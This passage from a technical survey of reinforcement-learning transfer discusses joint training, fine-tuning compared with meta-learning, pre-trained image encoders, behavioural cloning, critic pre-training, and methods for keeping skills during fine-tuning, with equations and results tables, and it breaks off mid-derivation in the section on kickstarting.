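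In one of two smaller experiments on joint training, a single agent learned to control seven simulated bodies, copies of the standard walking and swimming robots. It trained for 500 million steps in total, or about 71 million per body, compared with 100 million for agents that each learned one body. The joint agent became competent with all seven and learned the two-legged walker better than the agent trained only on that body.

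The other experiment tested what happens when the mixture of tasks changes. An agent trained on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, and its performance on medium levels fell during the last stage. This was a single run, but it illustrates that joint training prevents forgetting only while the tasks stay in the mixture. Fine-tuning on one target task removes all the others from the mixture at once.

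### Car-Ramp

In one of the hand-made levels, Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap to reach its target. It needs a run-up, so it must first drive away from the target. This is awkward because the agent also receives a small reward for progress at every step:

$$R_t^d = \kappa\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the green and blue shapes, and κ sets the size of the reward. Ignoring the discount, the rewards in an episode sum to κ times the total reduction in distance, so reversing doesn't lower the total reward of a car that then accelerates and clears the gap. But a policy that has never cleared the gap has only been penalized for reversing, so every update trains it to stay close to the edge.

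A PPO agent trained from scratch on this level for 1 billion steps never reached the target. The general agent, which had never seen the level, solved it about 5% of the time before fine-tuning and reliably after a small amount of fine-tuning.

In the two-action task, too, a 5% success rate was enough to learn fairly quickly, whereas the agent trained from scratch had no successes to learn from.

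Matthews and colleagues stress that such rescues are the exception, occurring on only 2 of their 74 hand-made levels, Car-Ramp and the hard two-legged walking task. The Car-Ramp result also depends on a single pre-trained agent, although the rest of the experiment was repeated with five random seeds. Another pre-trained agent might have started at 10%, or at zero, in which case fine-tuning might have failed too. The general agent also had far more total experience, because it had already trained for 5 billion steps on other levels.

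For most tasks in Kinetix, pre-training speeds up PPO on levels it can eventually learn from scratch. The two levels that PPO learned only with pre-training are a different and stronger kind of evidence, because five or ten times as much training from scratch might not have helped at all on those levels.

### Fine-tuning against meta-learning

Joint training optimises the policy only for the source tasks, whereas meta-learning optimises directly for fast learning on new tasks. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared joint training followed by fine-tuning with three well-known meta-learning methods.

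- **Reptile** takes several training steps on one source task, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with another task.
- **RL²** gives the policy a recurrent network, whose memory carries over between episodes of the same task. Training teaches the network to use that memory, so that on a new task it improves from experience without any change to its weights.
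- **PEARL** compresses recent experience into a short list of numbers that describes the task, and the agent bases its behaviour on this description. Its weights also stay fixed on a new task.

Reptile is the closest to joint training. If θ′ stands for the weights after *k* steps on one task, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

When *k* = 1, the difference θ′ − θ is just the learning rate α times the task's gradient *g*, so Reptile is ordinary joint training that handles one task at a time. When *k* = 2, and ignoring sampling noise, the difference is approximately

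$$\theta' - \theta \approx 2\alpha g + \alpha^2 H g$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected return. The vector *Hg* is the gradient of ½|*g*|², so the additional term moves the weights towards places where the task's gradient is steeper and a few steps of training gain more. This is a sensible thing to want from a starting point. But the term is multiplied by the square of a small learning rate, and in reinforcement learning the estimates of *g* are noisy, so its practical effect may be slight.

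Mandi and colleagues ran the comparison on three benchmarks, using the reinforcement learning algorithm they considered the established choice for each. Only one benchmark used a policy-gradient method.

| Benchmark | Algorithm | Source tasks | Target tasks | Result of joint training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | PPO | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 unseen levels | Ahead of Reptile, RL² and training from scratch |
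| RLBench | C2F-ARM | 10 robot-arm tasks | 1 unseen task, in 5 different splits | Level with Reptile, ahead of PEARL, and ahead of training from scratch when the agent had no demonstrations |
| Atari | Rainbow | Up to 10 games | 5 unseen games | No consistent advantage over training from scratch |

Coinrun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The PPO agents pre-trained for 100 million steps and then fine-tuned on each test level for 2 million steps, which is only about 30 batches of 65,536 steps. Joint training still gave the fastest learning and the best final scores. Reptile improved on the test levels but trailed the jointly trained policy, and RL² did not improve.

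The number of training levels mattered, as it had for Taiga and colleagues. Pre-training always lasted 100 million steps, so agents had a million steps per level with 100 levels and only 10,000 with 10,000 levels. The agents with more levels still had better zero-shot scores and gained more from fine-tuning. The two studies used different actor-critic algorithms and different games, and in both a fixed training budget worked better when spread over many related tasks.

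RLBench consists of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as lifting blocks or pushing buttons, in which the agent earns a reward only on success. The C2F-ARM algorithm learns the values of possible arm movements from camera images and stored experience, starting with a few demonstrations. Without demonstrations on the new task, a pre-trained agent learned much better than one trained from scratch. One or two demonstrations considerably improved agents trained from scratch but helped pre-trained agents less. This suggests that pre-training and demonstrations help in much the same way, by getting the agent to its first rewards.

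On Atari, each agent had 100,000 steps on a new game, or about two hours of play. Results varied widely by game. A Reptile agent pre-trained on 10 games did clearly better on Assault than an agent trained from scratch, but worse on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Because the agents used Rainbow, a value-based method, these results do not show how PPO or IMPALA would have done on the same games.

Mandi and colleagues attribute PEARL's failure to the kind of tasks it faced. Researchers usually test meta-learning on variations of one task, such as a simulated animal that must run forwards in one version and backwards in another. The two versions look the same, so the agent has to work out from its rewards which one it is in, and PEARL's description of the task is essential. In the three benchmarks here, the agent can identify the task by looking at the scene. A policy can succeed at all the training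 tasks without using the description, so PEARL may never learn to produce a useful one for an unfamiliar task.

Fine-tuning matched or beat meta-learning on new tasks that were easy to tell apart. Agents that must identify hidden differences between tasks within a few episodes may still need a method like RL² or PEARL. The comparison also put those two methods at a disadvantage, because they could not update their weights on the new task, while fine-tuning could. Mandi and colleagues followed the original designs, but mention later work that improved such methods by adding gradient updates.

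The comparison with Reptile has no such imbalance, and a second result supports it. Nichol and colleagues tried a version of Reptile on Sonic and report in a footnote that it did worse than joint training. Two of them, Alex Nichol and John Schulman, had published a study of Reptile and related methods the same year, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. For a PPO agent with a few million steps or less on the target task, joint training seems at least as good as Reptile, and it is simpler and takes less compute.

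### Network size

A joint policy has to fit the skills for every source task into one set of weights, so one would expect it to need a larger network than a specialist. The small networks researchers have long used for Atari are often adequate for learning a single game, but Taiga and colleagues found that increasing the size of both the policy and value networks became critical as the number of pre-training variants grew.

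Training on more source tasks may not help if the network is too small to learn from them. If a researcher adds task variants without enlarging the network and sees no benefit, the extra variety may have been useless, or the network may have been too small to benefit from it. Only a test with networks of several sizes can separate the two explanations.

Larger networks also perform better without any transfer. In the Atari experiments of Espeholt and colleagues, agents trained separately on each game had a mean score of 958% with a deep network and 466% with a shallow one. The deep network did better with every reinforcement learning algorithm they tried. A fair baseline therefore needs the same architecture with random starting weights, like the random columns in progressive networks.

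The Sonic policy used the small convolutional network that Schulman and colleagues had used for single Atari games. After joint training it scored above 9,000 on nine of the 47 training levels, which means it usually completed them, and below 2,000 on nine others. A larger network might have raised the low scores, and Nichol and colleagues suggest trying better architectures in future work. But some of the low scores are probably due to poor exploration. Labyrinth Zone Act 2, which has a long detour to the left, was among the nine worst levels at 1,338, and a larger network would not help there if the agent seldom finds the detour.

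The Kinetix policy was also small by current standards, with two transformer layers followed by five layers of 128 units, although it trained for 5 billion steps. Matthews and colleagues did not test larger versions, but they suggest that their environment could help to study network capacity. The agent did significantly worse when they replaced the list of objects in its input with one long string of numbers in a fixed order, because it then had to learn that the order of the objects does not matter. Changing the input format can therefore help one policy learn many tasks without adding weights.

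## Pre-training the image encoder, the actor and the critic from data

Joint training needs a simulator, and in Kinetix it took billions of steps. Recorded data such as photographs, videos or logs of an expert at work are often easier to obtain, but each kind can train only part of an agent. Photographs contain no actions, so they can train only the image encoder, the layers that turn a picture into features. Recordings of an expert's actions can also train the actor. The critic needs recordings that include rewards.

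### The image encoder

Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, trained an encoder without actions or rewards. They took 700,000 video frames, mostly of people handling objects, hid about three quarters of each frame, and trained a transformer to fill in the missing pixels. They then froze the encoder and used PPO to train a small actor and a small critic on its features and the robot's joint positions and velocities.

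The eight test tasks used a simulated robot arm with either a gripper or a four-fingered hand, and included reaching, opening a cabinet and picking up a box. On seven of them, the agents learned better than agents whose frozen encoder had learned to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The largest gap in success rate was 80 percentage points. On five tasks, the agents nearly matched an agent that received the objects' exact positions instead of images.

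The encoder's pre-training clearly mattered. With random, frozen weights, success rates were at or near zero on six of the eight tasks. Pre-training the encoder to fill in ImageNet pictures instead of the video frames gave worse results on seven. Frozen features had transferred badly in the 2016 Atari experiments, but those features were learned from a single game, not 700,000 varied pictures.

None of these comparisons is with training from scratch. Xiao and colleagues did test two agents whose encoders learned from the robot's own camera images, and the pre-trained encoder beat both over the same number of steps. But those agents had to train the same large transformer, which seems very hard to do with PPO. When they unfroze the encoder on one picking task, all six runs had zero success, three from random weights and three from pre-trained weights.

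*On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a better baseline. It kept the eight tasks and the PPO settings but replaced the transformer with a few convolutional layers, trained from scratch. One version also randomly shifted the images by a few pixels while training the critic. This small network did about as well as the frozen encoders on most tasks. Two other pre-trained encoders did no better overall, and none of the three was best on every task.

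The main advantage of the frozen encoder was speed. A PPO iteration took 11.9 seconds with the fastest pre-trained encoder and 19.4 seconds with the small network, because the algorithm did not have to update the frozen weights. With DrQ-v2, an off-policy actor-critic method, however, the small network was faster, at 10.2 seconds per 1,000 frames against 13.0.

Hansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing gain. One is that the encoders learned from real photographs and then had to interpret simulated images. In a separate test, they let the encoders adapt to the simulated images during behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. The best encoder's success rate rose from 64% to 81%, compared with 63% for the small network trained from scratch, but only when the training images were randomly shifted. The transformer encoder of Xiao and colleagues got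 worse with adaptation. The other explanation is that the tasks are visually simple, so an encoder has little to learn when, for example, the agent always sees the same blue box on the same table.

If that is right, pre-trained encoders should help more in tasks that require the agent to recognise many things, and the evidence from navigation fits. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) used the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It trained navigation agents on the encoder's features with DD-PPO, a version of PPO for many machines. In one simulated home, the agent had to find an object of a named type, such as an apple. It succeeded in 47% of episodes, against 34% with an encoder of the same size that had learned to classify ImageNet. In a second simulator, Habitat, the success rates for the same kind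 of task were 18% and 13%. When the agent only had to reach given coordinates, they were 97% and 94%.

These figures compare one pre-trained encoder with another, so they are not transfer scores. The closest thing to a from-scratch baseline is an entry on Habitat's public leaderboard. It used the same type of network, trained with DD-PPO, and had a success rate of zero even though it also received depth images. Khandelwal and colleagues did not train that agent, so its settings may explain part of the gap.

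Differences between encoders can also be noise. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, tested 14 frozen encoders with DrQ-v2 on two sets of simulated robot tasks. CLIP was among the best on one set and the worst on the other. When they repeated the first set with six new random seeds, one encoder's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. A 20-point gap between two encoders can therefore be due to chance, even with six runs of each. Williams and Polydoros (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used two tasks to compare three pre-trained encoders with a network trained from scratch. Which did better depended on the task, though the pre-trained encoders trained faster and needed to store less experience.

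When the encoder is fine-tuned during reinforcement learning, the benefit of pre-training can also depend on the algorithm. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tuned several pre-trained encoders on three simulated robot-arm tasks. All of them outperformed random initial weights with PPO, but only the study's own encoder did with EXPO, an off-policy algorithm. A possible reason is that PPO trains the encoder partly through the actor's loss, so features that help predict an expert's actions are useful immediately, whereas EXPO trains it only through the critic's loss, which requires features that carry information about how actions affect future reward.

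### Cloning the actor

Behavioural cloning adjusts the policy to make each recorded action more probable in the state where the expert took it. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over *N* recorded pairs of state and action. Its gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, with the advantage fixed at 1 and the expert's actions in place of the agent's own. Cloning thus assumes that every recorded action was right. It also provides no practice in states the expert never reached, and small errors can carry the agent into such states. Reinforcement learning can then correct these errors, provided that the cloned policy succeeds often enough to give it something to learn from.

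*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO on 15 simulated tasks, with actors cloned from deliberately mediocre experts that scored about 65% of the target. PPO from scratch reached the target on only 6 of the tasks within a million steps. With a cloned actor, it reached the target on all 15 and needed roughly 70% fewer steps on those 6. The step counts include the expert recordings, which were 100 to 50,000 steps long, but not the steps needed to train the experts.

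The best-known early example at a large scale is *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which used online videos to clone the behaviour of people playing Minecraft. These videos do not include the players' key presses, so the researchers paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours of play with the keys and mouse movements, and trained a network on these recordings to infer the actions from the video. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, which the researchers used to train a policy by cloning. They then fine-tuned the policy with a relative of PPO, rewarding it for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The same training from random weights earned almost no reward. The fine-tuned agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, each about 12,000 actions long.

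During fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the usual entropy bonus with a penalty for drifting from the cloned policy:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \rho\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ρ is the strength of the penalty, which was reduced during training. The penalty pulls the policy towards human play instead of random key presses. It grows sharply when fine-tuning nearly eliminates an action that the cloned policy sometimes takes. With two actions, for example, lowering the probability of one from 5% to 4% gives a divergence of about 0.001, while lowering it from 5% to 0.1% gives about 0.15.

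Baker and colleagues wanted to protect skills such as smelting iron. The cloned agent had seen players use furnaces but never got far enough to smelt iron itself. Without the penalty, fine-tuning could erase that skill long before the agent had collected the materials to use it.

Cloning followed by policy-gradient training is most widely used in language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from a model that had learned to predict the next word of human text, and cloned answers written by people. It then applied PPO with a reward from a second network, which had learned which answers people prefer. It, too, penalised drift from the cloned policy, and it initialised the critic with the reward network's weights. A transfer score would be meaningless here because PPO from scratch would have no reward to learn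 from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, random weights would produce a particular ten-piece answer about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts.

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to much smaller language agents that started from random weights. A larger expert model played each of three text environments, and the small agent cloned its successful episodes before training with PPO. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, an agent with 5 million parameters reached 14.3 achievements per episode, compared with 12 for the expert. In Alfworld-Dialogue, where the agent does household chores and asks about missing instructions, it solved 74.4% of unseen test tasks, compared with 67.9% for the expert. In WebShop, an online-shopping simulation, plain PPO reached only 50%, while the expert reached 70%.

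Sorokin and colleagues also tested PPO with two additions, a penalty for drifting from the cloned policy and occasional further training on the expert's answers. This raised the WebShop result to 67.2% and the Crafter result to 15.4, but lowered success on the Alfworld-Dialogue validation tasks from 93.3% to 83.3%. The penalty applied only to the language part of the agent's response, which in Alfworld-Dialogue included the commands themselves, so it may have held back the behaviour that PPO was trying to improve. The researchers always used both additions together, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown.

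ZeroHero compares PPO with the cloned agent and the expert, which shows that reinforcement learning can improve on imitation. It does not train the same agents with PPO from random weights, so it does not measure how much training imitation saved. The gains from further practice also shrank quickly. A version that played Crafter from images rose from 9.0 achievements after cloning to 18.5 after 50 million decisions, but reached only 19.2 after a billion.

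### Actions missing from the recordings

A cloned policy can be a bad start for reinforcement learning even when it performs well. If the expert takes an action 10% of the time in some state, and the recordings include 10 visits to that state, the chance that the action never appears in them is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. The policy that best fits the recordings then gives the action a probability of zero. If fine-tuning relies on the agent's own attempts, the agent can never learn that the action is useful.

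Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, proved that this can make fine-tuning fail entirely. They constructed tasks where, when there are too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible sets of them produce a cloned policy that excludes every near-optimal policy. No amount of practice with the cloned policy helps. A neural network's probabilities never reach exactly zero, but cloning can push them close enough to make learning very slow, as in the two-action example.

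Making the cloned policy act randomly some of the time restores the missing actions, but it also adds mistakes in states where the demonstrations already show clearly what to do. To keep the policy as good as plain cloning, the randomness has to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, which makes the missing actions rare again.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness only where the recordings leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. In the simplest setting, with a separate entry for every state, plain cloning and their estimate are

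$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

where *n*(*s*) is the number of recorded visits to the state, *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the expert took the action there, and *A* is the number of possible actions. The second formula is the average of all policies the expert might have had, weighted by how well each explains the recordings (the posterior, in Bayesian statistics). It assumes that all policies were equally likely beforehand. With 4 actions and 10 visits, an action that never appears gets a probability of 1/14, or 7%. After 1,000 visits without it, the probability is 0.1%, because by then the expert very probably avoids it.

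The method mixes this estimate into the cloned policy with a small weight. With a weight of a tenth, the missing action in the example would have a probability of 0.7%, which is enough for fine-tuning to start. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as plain cloning, up to a constant factor. They also proved that no method with that guarantee can, in general, give the expert's actions much more probability.

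Robots never visit exactly the same state twice, so counting is impossible. The practical version trains several networks to predict the expert's action, each on a different random resample of the recordings. Where their predictions differ, the expert's behaviour is uncertain. The method adds random noise to the recorded actions in proportion to that difference, then trains a single policy to clone the noisy actions.

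The researchers tested this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. After 1,000 or 2,000 practice episodes, they trained a value estimate on the results and used it to choose among several actions proposed by the policy. Averaged over the three tasks and both amounts of practice, the success rate was 62% with plain cloning and 71% with the posterior version. Adding the same amount of noise in every state gave 67%, so about half of the gain came without estimating uncertainty. Choosing among proposed actions is not a policy-gradient method, but the researchers also report better fine-tuning with one that resembles PPO.

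### A trained actor with an untrained critic

Cloning trains only the actor, so fine-tuning often starts with a competent actor and a random critic. Suppose the cloned policy earns a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.99, so that each state is worth about 100, while the new critic predicts values near 0. The five-step advantage estimate for every action is then about +4.9, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the agent did, as REINFORCE would without a baseline.

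Random errors that differ between states are worse. If two actions are equally good but the critic values the resulting states at 3 and −2, the estimated advantages differ by almost 5. The policy then learns to prefer the first action, and more data will not correct this until the critic improves. A cloned agent, unlike one that starts from scratch, has good behaviour to lose while the critic learns. In the experiments of Kernbach and colleagues, agents with a cloned actor fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps on two of the 15 tasks.

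They solved this by pre-training the critic too. They ran the cloned policy without changing it, recorded the return that followed each state, and trained the critic to predict those returns. They did not use the returns in the expert's recordings because the cloned policy behaves somewhat differently from the expert, and the critic has to predict the returns of the policy that PPO will start from.

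The table shows how many thousands of steps each agent needed to reach the target score on 8 of the 15 tasks, including the steps in recordings and test runs. The last two columns differ in how the critic learns before the actor changes. With critic warm-up, PPO first trains only the critic, with the actor frozen, until the critic's error stops falling.

| Task | From scratch | Cloned actor | Cloned actor, critic warm-up | Cloned actor, pre-trained critic |
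|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | not reached | 191 | 69 | 56 |
| Hopper | 588 | 87 | 89 | 31 |
| Ant | 544 | 191 | 157 | 99 |
| Reacher | 272 | 197 | 37 | 59 |
| FetchPickAndPlace | not reached | 210 | 90 | 106 |
| Humanoid | not reached | 52 | 88 | 53 |
| HumanoidStandup | 405 | 66 | 91 | 69 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 115 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 11.9 |

Pre-training the critic as well as the actor saved an average of 31% of the steps across the 15 tasks. On Walker2D, the agent spent about 50,000 steps on runs with the cloned policy and then needed only 6,000 steps of PPO. Pre-training the critic did not help on three tasks, although the loss was never more than 9%. Two of these involve a humanoid body, whose state has far more dimensions than the states in the other tasks. Kernbach and colleagues could not explain the exceptions.

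The 31% may overstate the effect of the critic. The method also let the test runs continue past the usual time limit, which saved about 10%, and froze most of the actor during fine-tuning, which saved about 22%. It is unclear whether the agents with only a cloned actor also had most of it frozen. The researchers also chose the length of the test runs separately for each task, and the total doesn't include the search for a good length.

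### Critic warm-up

Warm-up is simpler than the method of Kernbach and colleagues, but both fit the critic to the behaviour of a fixed policy. In their results, warm-up needed fewer steps than a cloned actor alone on only 7 of the 15 tasks. The agent does not improve while its actor is frozen, and this delay matters most when the cloned actor needs little further training. On Humanoid, warm-up took 46,000 steps, almost as many as the agent without warm-up needed in total.

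Practitioners still use warm-up widely. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robot hands for insertion tasks, keeps the actor frozen for the first 20 rounds of PPO after cloning. It also fixes the spread of the actions at a small value during this time, so that the critic learns about states close to those the cloned policy will visit. It then trains the actor at a hundredth of the learning rate used in the earlier training. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, starts PPO with a frozen pre-trained image encoder, a cloned actor, and a critic from an agent that learned the task from exact positions instead of images.

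For language models, the usual check on the critic is its explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A critic's explained variance is 1 − Var(*R* − *V*)/Var(*R*), where *R* is the return the agent received and *V* is the critic's prediction. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the same number. *T1* (2026), which trains language models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, reports that a new critic started at −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was about 35 times the variance of the returns. Its explained variance stayed negative for roughly the first half of the run. With a critic trained beforehand on other terminal tasks, explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

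Using a critic that bad can be worse than using none. *EVPO* (2026) describes two changes to PPO for language models playing the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake. One trained the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the actor. The other subtracted the batch's average return instead of the critic's estimate for the first 25 or 50 steps. Both improved the results, so much of the early damage seems to have come from the critic's errors. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise found that briefly training the critic before PPO improved an image generator's final performance.

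### Pre-trained Q-functions

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a Q-function. This is a critic that, as in DQN, values each action in a state and not only the state itself. They used EXPO, in which a cloned policy proposes several actions, a second small policy adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

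They fine-tuned the same cloned policy on six simulated manipulation tasks, with a Q-function that was either pre-trained on the demonstrations or randomly initialized. The pre-trained Q-function gave little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it sped up early learning, the agents with and without it later converged to similar performance.

Dong and colleagues attribute this to the target of pre-training. The Q-function learns from the demonstrations how valuable actions are if the agent keeps behaving like the cloned policy, but fine-tuning requires their value under the better policy it is working towards. The researchers tested this with a cloned policy that already succeeded almost every time, and its Q-function still ranked actions somewhat differently from one learned through reinforcement learning. Three methods that used only the recorded data to push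 the Q-function towards a better policy before fine-tuning made no difference.

A second problem is that a single cloned policy proposes very similar actions in each state, so the Q-function learns how good the state is but not which action is best there. Cloning several policies from the same data, running all of them, and training the Q-function on the combined experience performed 1.26 times as well as ordinary pre-training, although it required extra runs in the environment.

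The two findings are compatible because the methods use their critics differently. PPO's critic estimates the current policy's average return. At the first update, the current policy is the cloned one, so runs of that policy supply the right target, and PPO's limit on each update keeps the target from changing quickly. EXPO chooses actions with its Q-function, which therefore has to rank actions that may hardly appear in the demonstrations.

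The pre-training data also differed, with Kernbach and colleagues using fresh runs of the cloned policy and Dong and colleagues using the expert's recordings. EXPO keeps those recordings in its buffer during fine-tuning, so a randomly initialized Q-function can learn from them from the start and is at less of a disadvantage to a pre-trained one. Under PPO, a new critic has to learn from the actor's latest runs. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so they cannot establish which of these differences matters most.

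Some methods therefore skip critic pre-training and start with a new critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an off-policy algorithm and a warm-up lasting only 0.5% of training. Letting the new critic influence the actor during the warm-up generally worked better than continuing behavior cloning. This is the opposite of the advice for PPO, which is to freeze the actor. The critic converged quickly enough to be useful almost immediately.

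Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MA-FPPO*, found large gains from keeping only the pre-trained actor. They pre-trained policies for teams of cooperating agents on recorded data, discarded the Q-functions from that stage, and fine-tuned with PPO and a new critic. Across 38 comparisons with the same amount of online practice, the pre-trained teams did 29.8% better on average than teams trained from scratch. The pre-trained teams also had the recorded data, so the gain is most valuable where recordings already exist.

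## Keeping pre-trained skills during fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, updates from the states an agent visits first can ruin its pre-trained behaviour in states it reaches later. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that this forgetting often cancels the gain from pre-training.

In supervised learning, forgetting is usually not a problem if only the target task matters, because the training data cover the whole task from the first batch. A reinforcement learning agent has to start at the beginning of the task, so it can lose a pre-trained skill before it reaches the part that requires it. Progressive networks prevent this by freezing the pre-trained columns, but a single fine-tuned network needs some other protection.

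### An agent that forgets the way home

Wołczyk and colleagues built a small example, AppleRetrieval, that is simple enough to work out by hand. The agent starts at home, walks right to an apple *M* steps away, and then walks left to get back. Each step in the correct direction earns 1 and each step in the wrong direction costs 1. The agent's only input, *o*, is −*c* on the way out and +*c* on the way home, and its policy has just two weights:

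$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,o+b)}}$$

Pre-training covers only the walk home, so the agent learns to go left when *o* = +*c*. Fine-tuning then starts at home, where the agent has to learn to go right. If a gradient step raises the logit (*wo* + *b*) by δ on the way out, it changes the logit on the way home by

$$\delta\,\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}$$

When *c* = 1, the two parts of the task do not interfere. When *c* = 0.1, their inputs are almost identical, and 98% of every change learned on one part carries over to the other. Suppose pre-training started from zero weights and taught the agent to go left 99% of the time on the way home. With *c* = 0.1, it will also go left about 99% of the time on the way out. If it then learns to go right 90% of the time on the way out without practising the walk home, its probability of going left on the way home drops to about 12%.

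In the REINFORCE experiments, forgetting got worse as *c* shrank. It also got worse when the apple was placed further away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part of the task it already knew.

### The state coverage gap and the imperfect cloning gap

AppleRetrieval is an example of what Wołczyk and colleagues call the state coverage gap, where the pre-trained agent is good at a later part of the target task but has never practised the early part. Another example is a robot arm that can pick up and place objects and now has to open a drawer first. In their experiment, the arm forgot how to handle objects before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn how to handle them.

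In the imperfect cloning gap, pre-training covers the whole task but leaves the agent slightly worse than the expert it copied. Its errors add up, so it seldom gets far. For example, in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, a network that had cloned a strong bot rarely left the first level, although the bot often went deeper. Fine-tuning therefore updates the network almost entirely on first-level play, which can make it forget whatever it had learned about deeper levels.

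### Four retention methods

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four existing methods, three of which add a term to the training loss. In the formulas, π<sub>\*</sub> is the pre-trained policy and π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy being fine-tuned.

- **Behavioural cloning on stored states** keeps a buffer *B* of states from pre-training and penalises the agent for acting differently in them:

$$L_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

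- **Kickstarting** uses the same divergence, but on the states that the agent visits during fine-tuning:

$$L_{KS} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** needs no states during fine-tuning. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old behaviour:

$$L_{EWC} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{*,i})^2$$

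- **Episodic memory** keeps old experience in the replay buffer, where the algorithm trains on it alongside new experience. In their robot experiments, 10,000 old steps took up a protected tenth of the buffer.

In the EWC formula, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is the Fisher information of weight *i*. Rusu and colleagues used the same measure of sensitivity, calculated for features instead of weights, to see which columns a progressive network relied on. If one weight has *F* = 4 and another has *F* = 0.01, moving each by 0.5 adds 1 and 0.0025 to the penalty, respectively.

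Cloning and episodic memory require old data, while kickstarting and EWC need only the old network. Episodic memory works only with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, because PPO has no replay buffer. None of the added losses protects the critic, since forgetting in the critic does not directly change how the agent acts.

### Where kickstarting came from

*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson et al., 2018) introduced the method as a way to train a new network with help from an older one. The student chose its own actions, and its loss combined reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the teacher. The penalty was multiplied by a weight λ that could change during training. Because the student started from random weights and could have a different architecture, the teacher influenced it only through this penalty.

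"Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning" used IMPALA on the 30 DeepMind Lab tasks and scored agents by their average percentage of human performance, capped at 100 on each task. With a small network of two convolutional layers as its teacher, a large network with 15 reached a score of 50 after 5.3 billion frames, against 8.1 billion from scratch. With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student needed only 0.85 billion frames to reach 50 and finished at 73.8, against 51.9 from scratch. These frame counts exclude the frames used to train the teachers.

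The student also learned to play laser tag against either one opponent or three, taught by an expert trained on each version. The three-opponent expert had mastered its version, but rewards against a single opponent were so rare that the other expert had learned nothing.

The table gives scores with one small teacher under different schedules for λ.

| Agent | After 1 billion frames | After 10 billion frames |
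|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, from scratch | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large network, from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Student, λ = 1 throughout | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Student, λ = 2 throughout | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Student, λ falling from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ falling from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Student, λ tuned automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student learned quickly and then stalled near its teacher's final score. The two-action task from earlier explains why. If the teacher gives the rewarded action probability *q* and the student gives it probability *p*, the student's gradient becomes

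$$p(1-p) + \lambda(q-p)$$

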